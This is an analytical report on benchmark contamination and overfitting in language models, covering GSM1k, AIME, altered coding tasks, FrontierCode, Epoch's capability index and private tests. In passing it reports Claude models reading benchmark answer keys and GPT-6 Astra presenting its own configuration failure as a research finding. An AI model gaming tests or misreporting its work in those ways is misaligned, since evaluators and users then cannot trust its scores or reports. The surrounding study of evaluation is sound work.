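The leading models may have seen GSM8K even if GSM1k shows no sign of it, because recall adds much less to a strong model's score than to a weak one's. If two models have both memorized half of the test, one that can solve 60% of the problems unaided gains 20 points, while one that can solve 95% gains only 2.5, which would be hard to detect with GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation, that strong models have learned enough arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they trained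 on the old ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and they doubt that the company took special care to keep GSM8K out of the data for its largest model alone. Even the most overfitted models solved many of the new problems, so none of them relied only on memorized answers.

By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on GSM8K, which left later ones almost no room to fall. More recent evidence comes from smaller or less finished models. In the Factory-GSM experiments, which kept the mathematics but changed the stories, scores fell further for models trained on benchmark-like data. Contamination has also continued. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that some of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's outputs contained GSM8K's worked solutions as well as its questions and answers. If recall adds about 5 points to ERNIE's GSM8K score, as estimated, the model should score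 about 86% on GSM1k's new problems, so running it on GSM1k could test the estimate directly.

### AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

The American mathematics competition AIME has 30 problems each year. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, has scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions for 12 models from Western developers and seven from Chinese ones. The Western models' scores were an average of 10% (4.5 percentage points) lower on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, and the Chinese models' scores were 21% (13.7 points) lower. The p-value for the difference in relative falls is 0.09, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time if the two groups were alike.

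Models that started from similar scores can fall by very different amounts:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 90.3 | 88.3 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | 89.3 | 76.0 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 87.7 | 1.0 |
| MiniMax-M1 80k | 84.7 | 61.0 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 84.0 | 82.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3 | 73.3 | 9.0 |

So weak models falling further doesn't fully explain the gap. Comparing only the top models also barely narrows the gap in relative falls, from 11 percentage points to 9. But Qwen3, a Chinese model, fell as little as o3, and with only seven Chinese models, a few large falls determine the average.

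Relative falls also give a lot of weight to models with low scores. GPT-4o dropped from 15% to 6%, which counts as a fall of 60%, although it lost only 9 points. Without GPT-4o, the average Western fall would be about 6% and the gap between the groups would be wider. However, the models are not independent. Three of the seven Chinese entries come from DeepSeek, and two are versions of Kimi K2, whose scores are almost identical for 2024 and 7.5 points apart for 2025. A p-value that treats all seven as independent overstates the strength of the evidence.

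Other testers' scores show a smaller gap between Chinese and Western models. In scores from GAIR, a research group, Chinese models lost 19.4% and Western models 15.6%. In scores from Vals, an evaluation company, they lost 11.2% and 10.8%. Both groups tested a different selection of models that included more weak ones, so their scores do not refute the original result, but they show how much it depends on which models are tested.

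A harder exam is unlikely to explain the general decline, because human candidates did about 4% better in 2025 than in 2024. Difficulty could still explain part of the decline if the 2025 exam had more of the problems that models do especially badly on, such as combinatorics (counting possibilities).

The models' training dates are a bigger problem. The 2025 problems were public by February 12 of that year, and only three of the 19 models came out before then: o1, GPT-4o and the first DeepSeek V3. Their scores fell by 2.9, 9.0 and 13.2 points, respectively. Any of the other 16 may have been trained on both exams, so a small fall could mean that both scores are inflated. Some of the 2025 problems also had close equivalents online before the exam, which would also make the falls too small. The comparison is therefore modest evidence that some Chinese models of 2025 had narrower mathematical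 skills than their scores on the 2024 exam suggested. It doesn't show whether contamination, targeted practice or something else was responsible, and all of these models are now more than a year old.

### MaxxBench and altered coding tasks

Researchers suspected coding agents of remembering their tests before the current models came out. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) argued that the usual way of testing on SWE-bench may overstate how well models solve new problems. DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, should be less vulnerable to memorization. Epoch AI describes it as 113 long programming tasks in 91 open-source projects. Its creators wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model cannot have learned the fix from a project's public history. Once the tasks are public, however, developers can train on them or on similar ones.

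MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, tests for overfitting by altering 89 of the DeepSWE tasks. It changes a requirement or some of the starting code, for instance so that file names must be in lower case, and adjusts the reference solution and tests to match. An agent that understands the task should still be able to solve the altered version, but one that has learned the familiar version may not. Lo and Lo found that the changes sharply reduced many agents' scores.

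Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* with two models from Chinese developers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 75.8% of attempts on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 83.8% and 68.0%. The researchers used the same harness for both versions, with four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. They left out attempts for which the tests returned no result.

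These falls of 13.3 and 15.8 points are probably too large to be chance. Variation between attempts alone gives each a standard error of about 4 points. Also treating the 89 tasks as a sample of all the tasks that could have been altered could raise the standard error to as much as 7 points, and DeepSeek's fall would then be just short of two standard errors. The two falls differ by only 2.5 points, so there is no evidence that either model is more overfitted than the other.

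It is harder to tell whether the altered tasks are more difficult. Both models kept just over 80% of their original score. If every alteration added one requirement, and any competent agent missed it 18% of the time, the scores would fall to about 62% and 69% even without overfitting. A programmer can easily use lower-case file names, but agents sometimes overlook instructions in long tasks, and a change to the starting code can affect many other parts of a program.

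How an agent fails would be more informative than its total score. If it uses the original file names when its instructions forbid them, it is probably following the familiar version of the task, as K3.1 Pro did when it kept applying hidden rules from Terminal-Bench after researchers had changed the task. Another check would be to write completely new tasks, alter half of them in the same way, and test the agents on both halves. If the altered half were no harder, the fall in scores on DeepSWE's tasks would be good evidence of overfitting.

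The replication tested just two models, neither from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and their scores fell by about the same amount. This could mean that both had overfitted to DeepSWE equally, or that the alterations made the questions equally harder for both. Results for closed models would also help distinguish these explanations, because the drop for a model whose developer had not trained on DeepSWE would show how much difficulty the alterations add.

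### FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, covers the leading closed models. The maintainers of open-source projects write its tasks and marking criteria, and according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, they would accept any patch that satisfies the criteria. A patch that fails a "blocking" criterion scores zero. Otherwise the score is a weighted sum over all the criteria.

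Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for eight models on version 1.1 of the benchmark and on version 2.0, which came out in October 2026. Each model is scored at the level of reasoning effort where it did best.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 | 20% |
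| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 | 52% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 | 45% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 | 56% |

The falls were to be expected, because Cognition designed the new tasks to be harder. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than in version 1.1, and the software projects are 25% larger. The new tasks also have 43% more blocking criteria than the original version. Many of the criteria test thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in neighbouring code.

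Gemini 4 Argon's score fell 12 points more than Opus 5.5's, taking it from 7 points behind on the old version to 19 points behind on the new one. Overfitting would easily explain this. If Gemini's old score was inflated and Opus's was not, Gemini would lose the inflated points as well as the points every model loses because the new version is harder.

The larger number of criteria does not explain why Gemini's and Kimi K3's scores fell so far. If a score were the chance of meeting every blocking criterion, all the criteria were equally hard, and version 2.0 had 43% more of them, Opus 5.5 would score about 42%, Gemini 34% and Kimi K3 31%. Opus scored slightly higher than that, and the other two scored much lower. Either the weaker models' old scores were inflated, or the new criteria test something those models are particularly bad at.

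The pattern across all eight models favours the second explanation. On a straight line through the results of Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, each point on the old version corresponds to about 2.7 points on version 2.0. Five of the other six models lie within 2.5 points of this line, and Gemini is almost exactly on it. A harder test can stretch the differences between models in this way without any overfitting. The new CIFAR-10 test did the same on a smaller scale, with 1.7 points for each point on the old test. Overfitting could produce the same line only if it increased steadily as the models got weaker. That is possible, since a developer whose model is behind has more reason to train for benchmarks, but the scores are no particular evidence for it.

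SWE-2 is the exception, scoring about 9 points below the line and dropping from third place to sixth. It is Cognition's own model, and its developers may have used version 1.1 to guide their work, which would be ordinary overfitting through repeated testing. SWE-2 may also simply handle small tasks well and large ones badly. Testing on new tasks as small as those in version 1.1, marked the same way, would distinguish between these explanations for SWE-2 and the other models.

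Some of the change could come from recall. Cognition took many tasks from changes that the projects had already made. The reference solution differed from the project's own in 60% of tasks in version 1.0, and differs in 80% in version 2.0. A model that has memorized the original fix therefore gets less help from it in version 2.0. But the solutions may differ only slightly, so it is hard to say how much this matters.

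Even if overfitting caused none of the falls in score, version 1.1 could still have been a biased measure of how well models do real programming work. It gave less weight to requirements that a user leaves unstated, so models that handle these badly scored closer to the leaders than they would in practice. Testing the models on new tasks of the same kind would not have revealed this bias.

### Other reasons for a low score on new tasks

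Closing a loophole can lower a score even when the questions are equally hard and memorized answers still work. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, examined how agents had passed existing benchmarks and found Claude models reading the answer key. An agent that does this will do worse on a benchmark that hides the key, even if its developers never trained it on either test.

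Designers also choose tasks because current models fail them. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, selected their final 100 programming tasks for difficulty against leading models, then tested seven such models five times each. On 80 of the tasks, no model got full credit in all five runs. Most of that is the intended result of the selection, so comparing these scores with those on an older benchmark would provide almost no evidence about overfitting. The paper deals well with faulty marking. Before release, the team checked that each task's grader gives full marks to the reference solution and none to the untouched code. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader must also correctly mark alternative solutions and lazy or deliberately deceptive ones.

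Comparisons across subjects are even weaker evidence of overfitting. Kimi K3's coding scores are similar to GPT-5.6's, but LatchBio found that on its biology benchmarks K3 performs more like the older Claude Opus 4.6. Moonshot may have overfitted K3 to coding benchmarks, or K3 may be very good at coding and less good at biology.

The table gives the falls in percentage points, with the older ImageNet result for comparison.

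| Comparison | Design | Models | Fall | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new test (2019) | Replica | Image classifiers | 11 to 14 | Harder pictures |
| GSM8K and GSM1k (Zhang and colleagues) | Replica | GPT, Gemini and Claude | Little or none | Too little room to fall |
| GSM8K and GSM1k (Zhang and colleagues) | Replica | Phi, Mistral and several other families | Up to 8 | Small differences in difficulty |
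| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Later edition | 12 Western models | 4.5 on average | Exposure to both exams |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Later edition | 7 Chinese models | 13.7 on average | Choice of models, mix of topics |
| DeepSWE and MaxxBench (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*) | Altered tasks | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 13.3, 15.8 | Added requirements make tasks harder |
| FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0 (Cognition) | New, harder version | Eight coding models | 9.1 to 26.5 | Larger tasks and stricter marking |

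## Does overfitting change model rankings or estimates of AI progress?

Overfitting can make a score much too high without changing which model comes first. It can also reorder models of similar strength while having little effect on a trend over several years. The evidence suggests that it explains only a small part of the progress measured since 2023, but that it could easily determine the order of the leading models and distort estimates of how far behind the others are.

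### Levels, rankings and trends

People use scores to judge how good a model is (its level), which of several models is better (a ranking) and how fast models are improving (a trend). Score inflation affects each of these judgments differently, as an invented example shows.

| Model | True score | Every score inflated by 10 | Newer models inflated more | Uneven inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, released in 2025 | 60 | 70 | 62 | 62 |
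| Y, released in 2026 | 66 | 76 | 78 | 82 |
| Z, released in 2026 | 70 | 80 | 82 | 74 |
| Rise in the best score | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

If every score is 10 points too high, Z still leads and the best score still rises by 10 points in a year. If developers overfit more in 2026 than in 2025, the ranking stays the same but progress looks twice as fast as it is. In the last column, some models' scores are inflated more than others', so Y appears to beat Z by 8 points although it is really 4 points worse.

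Equal contamination raises weak models' scores more than strong models' scores. If all three models had memorized the same 30% of the answers, they would score about 72, 76 and 79. The ranking would still be correct, but the best score would rise by only 7 points, from 72 to 79. Contamination that affects every model equally therefore makes progress look slower than it is.

The choice of harness can also change a model's score without changing its rank. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. Only the higher score suggests that AI has mastered these puzzles, but even at 63% Astra was well ahead of every other publicly released model.

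### Hardt's argument for rankings

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and train-before-test, argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he points out that accuracy figures rarely carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but the order of the models often does. Models that did better on CIFAR-10's tiny images generally did better on ImageNet too, and the ImageNet order carried over to many other datasets.

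The most demanding check used ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Years of competition on ImageNet had therefore led to designs that were better at learning to classify pictures in general, regardless of how the competition affected their scores.

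All the designs in that experiment learned from the same data, whereas language models learn from different data. Hardt accepts that this threatens their rankings, since a worse model may score higher if its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt's remedy is train-before-test. Ordinary rankings can be fragile. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, for example, fell from first place to last among four base models when its recited items counted as wrong.

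Hardt's other reservation applies even without overfitting. Many rankings combine several tasks, and some methods of combining them let weak models affect the order at the top. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks, and each model gets a point for every rival it beats on each task. A leads 2 points to 1. Two weak models then join the ranking. They lose to both A and B on the two tasks A won, but on the third they beat A and lose to B. A now has 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points and B has 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

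### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale even if they have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, which resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

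1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
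| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. An old model tested only on easy benchmarks can still be compared with a new one tested only on hard benchmarks, through models tested on both kinds. The program isn't given each model's release date or how much computing went into it, so the method doesn't assume that capability rises over time.

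Epoch AI's index can't measure absolute ability. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change its predictions, so Epoch AI has to fix the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If every model's scores were inflated in the same way, the effect would mainly be to lower the benchmarks' estimated difficulty.

A single capability index for each model predicts its benchmark scores fairly well. In the 2025 paper, the index explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also compared the index with METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. A linear fit using the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 individual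 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Combining benchmarks evidently reduces the influence of each one's peculiarities.

Claude models did better than the method predicted on the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding pictures, while Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different abilities. The method doesn't identify why a score is higher than expected, so the pattern could also come from overfitting to particular benchmarks.

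### What averaging can and cannot remove

Agreement between benchmarks is good evidence against a fault in just one of them, but much weaker evidence against a fault they share. Suppose that a model has taken ten equally informative benchmarks and would score about 50% on each without inflation, and that the rest of the index stays fixed. The table gives a rough calculation of how much 10 points of inflation would add to the model's estimated capability, and how long the same gain would take at the recent rate of 14 index points a year.

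| | Inflation on one benchmark | Inflation on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes like ARC-AGI's | 0.2 index points (5 days) | 1.9 index points (7 weeks) |
| Slopes like WeirdML's | 0.5 index points (2 weeks) | 5 index points (4 months) |

So leaking one benchmark barely changes a model's index score, but training for benchmarks in general could change it a lot. The error that benchmarks share may also come from something other than overfitting. If most benchmarks consist of clearly stated problems with checkable answers, a model that is unusually good at such problems will have a high index score and keep its lead on new problems of the same kind. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that it inherits the benchmarks' wrong answers and lack of realism.

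An error of a few index points matters most among the top models, whose scores are close. Mantell and Stewart reported on October 23, 2026, that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, GPT-6.1 Sol 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both 166. A modest difference in how hard their developers had trained for benchmarks could reorder all five, but could not plausibly put any of them below GPT-4, which scores 126.

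The ranking of the top models also depends on which benchmarks are included. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. It trailed by 164 to 167 on the version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks. Both rankings may be correct, since neither model is better overall if one is better at mathematics and the other at programming.

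### How fast models are improving

According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index rose by about 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning and by 14 points a year for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The faster trend began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini.

Overfitting to particular test items is unlikely to explain most of the acceleration. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the faster rate added about 14 index points beyond what the slower one would have. For inflated scores to account for all of that, a new model with a true score of 50% would have to score about 75% on benchmarks with slopes like WeirdML's and 95% on those with slopes like ARC-AGI's. This inflation would have to occur across the whole index and be absent from older models. The two coding models tested on MaxxBench's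 altered tasks scored only 13 and 16 points lower, and some of that drop may be because the altered tasks were harder.

A bias shared by many benchmarks is a more serious possibility. Developers train reasoning models with rewards on tasks that a program can check, and many benchmarks consist of such tasks. This training could have improved performance on those tasks much faster than on others. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to four, but METR too relies heavily on tasks that a program can grade.

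The evidence for a sudden change is also weaker than the two trend lines suggest. Ho and colleagues found that the rate nearly doubled in April 2024, before the first reasoning models. But when they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. In a later analysis, Epoch AI chose the dividing point based on a known change in how developers train models, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't address bias.

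The Remote Labor Index offers a check outside the usual question-and-answer tests by giving AI systems freelance projects to finish without help, including architectural drawings, animation and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved the July result, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. These rates are much lower than the models' scores on science and mathematics tests, but both show progress. Developers can also train models for freelance projects, though a finished animation is harder for a model to recall than a multiple-choice answer.

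Models can rely less on recall when a game is newly released. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Models know a lot about the game, which is nearly ten years old, so Epoch AI's researchers also tested them on a sequel released in 2026. The top models still did fairly well, with GPT-6 Astra winning 35% of runs at the hardest setting, so knowledge of the original game probably doesn't explain all of their success.

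But a high success rate at one difficulty doesn't guarantee success at another. On the original game, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%.

### How far behind are open models?

Of the important estimates, the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones seems the most likely to have been distorted by overfitting. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize more aggressively for benchmarks. If they do, the index would understate the gap.

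A 2026 comparison measured how many months open models lagged behind closed ones on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and recorded when the first closed model and the first open model reached each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek R1 reached in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. In the most recent results, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose items are not freely available, so the gap looked little more than half as large on public benchmarks. On both groups of benchmarks, however, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and has grown since.

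This is what one would expect if developers of open models had trained more for the public tests. Other explanations could account for some of the difference:

- Testers often run open models through outside companies to keep private questions private, and faults in those companies' systems can lower the scores.
- The private benchmarks cover different abilities, and include all three in the reasoning category, where the gap is largest.
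- Some closed developers have had access to parts of the "private" tests, including OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems, which could have inflated the closed models' scores instead.

All of these would widen the gap on private benchmarks even without any overfitting by open models. The factor of almost two is therefore a rough upper estimate of how much of the gap overfitting has hidden on these benchmarks, if the other faults are as described. The gap on practical work may be wider still, because closed developers tend to have more paying customers and more varied data from them, but the comparison did not test this.

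Epoch AI's index, which mixes public and private benchmarks, gives a gap close to the one on public benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, above GPT-5.3 Codex, released 5.3 months earlier, and just below GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months earlier. Kimi K3's 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7 is wide, corresponding to a gap of roughly three to seven months. On the cybersecurity version of the index, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October.

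Even the direction of the trend depends on the method. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and chose different benchmarks for each. They found that in each era, open models matched the first leading closed model in half the time it had taken in the era before. This can be true even if the gap is growing, because open developers may copy a new idea quickly and then fall behind as closed developers improve on it. On Epoch AI's index, an open model overtook o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, after 4.3 months, but overtaking o3, a later and stronger model, took 9.4 months. The halving is also based on only three eras.

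So closed models are clearly ahead, but the size of their lead is uncertain by a factor of about two. This uncertainty doesn't matter to someone deciding whether an open model is good enough for a particular job, because they can test the model on that job. But predicting when anyone will be able to download a model with a dangerous ability requires knowing the lead in months, and public benchmarks would probably make that date look too early.

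### Benchmark scores and real work

In autumn 2026 Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and staff graded the results by hand. The grade is the percentage of requirements that the output meets, and the requirements are those Epoch would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A grade of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

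That doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to replacing an employee, because they may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An error like that can make a report worthless even if it meets most of the other requirements.

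In the next round, the hand-graded scores differed from the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that the two models were roughly tied at the top of the index, but on the hand-graded work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

The gap is weak evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's benchmark scores were more inflated, because the index barely covers some of these tasks. A model can really be as good as its rival at mathematics and programming and still be worse at choosing what to put in a chart. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks and real work diverge: designers calibrate benchmarks to separate new models from old ones, designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the test. Only the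 third is overfitting, and testing the models on new items for the indexed benchmarks would help to distinguish it from the other explanations.

Chance could also have contributed. The October round had 11 tasks, with one attempt at each. If two equally good models typically differed by 25 points on a single task, the difference between their averages over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would then be unlikely but not extraordinary.

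Another collection, GDPx, has 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, and a different model won. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though they judged it bad at software engineering. If GPT-6.2 Astra's benchmark scores were mostly inflation, it should have done badly on both collections. The results fit better with the two models having different strengths.

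The hand-graded work is more informative about levels of capability. Ranking first on the index clearly doesn't mean a model can do a researcher's job unaided. But the results understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because the team drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first attempts, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the team keeps dropping mastered tasks, the average grade could stay near 65% for years while models take over more of the work.

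## Do private or regularly renewed tests solve the problem?

Keeping test items secret, or replacing them regularly, can stop models from recalling the answers. Neither measure stops developers from training on the same kind of task, picking the luckiest of many model versions or benefiting from a grader's bias. Outsiders also can't check a secret test, and scores from before and after a renewal aren't directly comparable.

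### What secrecy and renewal prevent

Developers can't train on test items they have never seen, so a private test prevents models from recalling the answers while it stays secret. A regularly renewed test can be public if its items are newer than the training data of the models being tested.

| Source of a misleading score | Does secrecy prevent it? | Does renewal prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of items | Yes, while the secret holds | Yes, for models trained before the items came out |
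| Training on the same kind of task | No | Only if the kind of task changes too |
| Picking the best of many versions | Only if the organizer limits submissions | Luck on the old items disappears, but developers can start again on the new ones |
| Biased marking | No, and outsiders may not notice it | No |

The second row matters because Olmo 3, for example, would have gotten the same inflated score on a secret set of MuSR mysteries after training on other mysteries of that kind. Chatbot Arena constantly gets new requests from users, but Meta could still test 27 private variants there.

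A test is also harder to keep secret from a language model than from a student. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that students remember little of an exam, whereas testing a closed model means sending every question to its developer's computers. The developer could store the questions and train on them later. It wouldn't receive the answer key, but it could pay experts to work out the answers.

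### Do private benchmarks stay useful for longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for properties that keep a benchmark useful. They recorded 14 properties of 60 text benchmarks, including age, size, who wrote the items and whether the test data was public. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level observed. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

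index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

and SE is the standard error of the difference. An index near 1 means that chance could easily explain the gap. On MATH-500 the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2% and the standard error was 3.4 points, so R was 0.30 and the index 0.92. The index was at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

That count depends on the researchers' unusual choice to replace the number of items with its square root, which treats MATH-500 as if it had about 22 items. They did this to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With all 500 items, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which counts as low. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the full number of items, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category,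 out of five. The order is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Private and public benchmarks did not differ significantly in saturation. In their summary of the study, Akhtar and Reuel list private test sets among the safeguards that do not prevent saturation.

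This is very weak evidence about secrecy, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks became saturated as often as the whole group, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four did. So even if none had become saturated, the result would not have met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Saturation is different from contamination. If five models master a subject, they will all score near 100% on a private test that none of them has seen. Contamination can even make a benchmark look less saturated, because a model that has memorized the answers may widen the gap between its score and the others. Private test data could prevent contamination completely and still have no effect on the index.

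Expert writing probably helps because experts write harder questions, which take models longer to master. It doesn't keep the questions out of training data. Experts wrote GPQA, and ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced over a third of GPQA's main set from memory. Models also master harder questions eventually. Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that had stayed unsaturated, but by November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* listed five entries with exactly 98.5% on its first version, which would give an index of 1.

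Renewing a test didn't guarantee a low index either. LiveBench, which its developers update regularly to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99 even though its top scores were only around 79%. The leading models performed about equally well on it but still had considerable room to improve.

### Secrecy and trust

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and changing it regularly, while making its design public. The content is the items, the answer key and the rules for marking and combining answers. The design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, along with the evidence that it measures that ability.

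The SAT, an American university admissions test, is the model for private tests. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Stanford's HELM publishes nearly everything, so anyone can check it, but developers can also train on it. Scale AI's SEAL rankings use secret questions, but Scale also supplies training data to AI developers. Its customers' models could score well because that data resembles the test, and outsiders would have trouble finding out.

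The argument for secrecy comes partly from economic models of incentives. Suppose a benchmark covers coding and mathematics. If developers know coding makes up 80% of the score, they will put most of their effort into coding. If the organizer instead announces that a coin toss will decide which subject counts for 80%, a cautious developer will work on both. Truong and colleagues cite a result by Ederer and colleagues (2018) that such a scheme can work better than the best fully open scheme when the people being tested dislike risk and know better than the organizer which ability they can improve most easily.

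Other models in their review are less favourable to secrecy. In one, secrecy makes the evaluation less accurate because the organizer doesn't know what the participants believe about the test. In another, participants who can share information can work out a hidden rule better than those who can't. Openness can also be better if developers respond to a known target by really improving at it. Much of this theory concerns people trying to satisfy an automated decision system, so it applies to benchmarks only by analogy.

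The proposal is also unclear about whether marking rules should be public. The paper's definition of private content includes them, but its conclusion lists scoring methods among the things to publish. Publishing them seems better, because outsiders could then see, for example, that a test gives no credit for "I don't know", and the organizer could still hide the questions and answers.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

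The trustworthiness of a private benchmark depends on the arrangements between its organizer and its funders. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath led to a dispute over such arrangements. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath in its first demonstration, when other leading models scored below 2%. After the funding became public, a contractor for Epoch AI complained that mathematicians who had contributed problems had not known about it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier.

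Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that it would receive without solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

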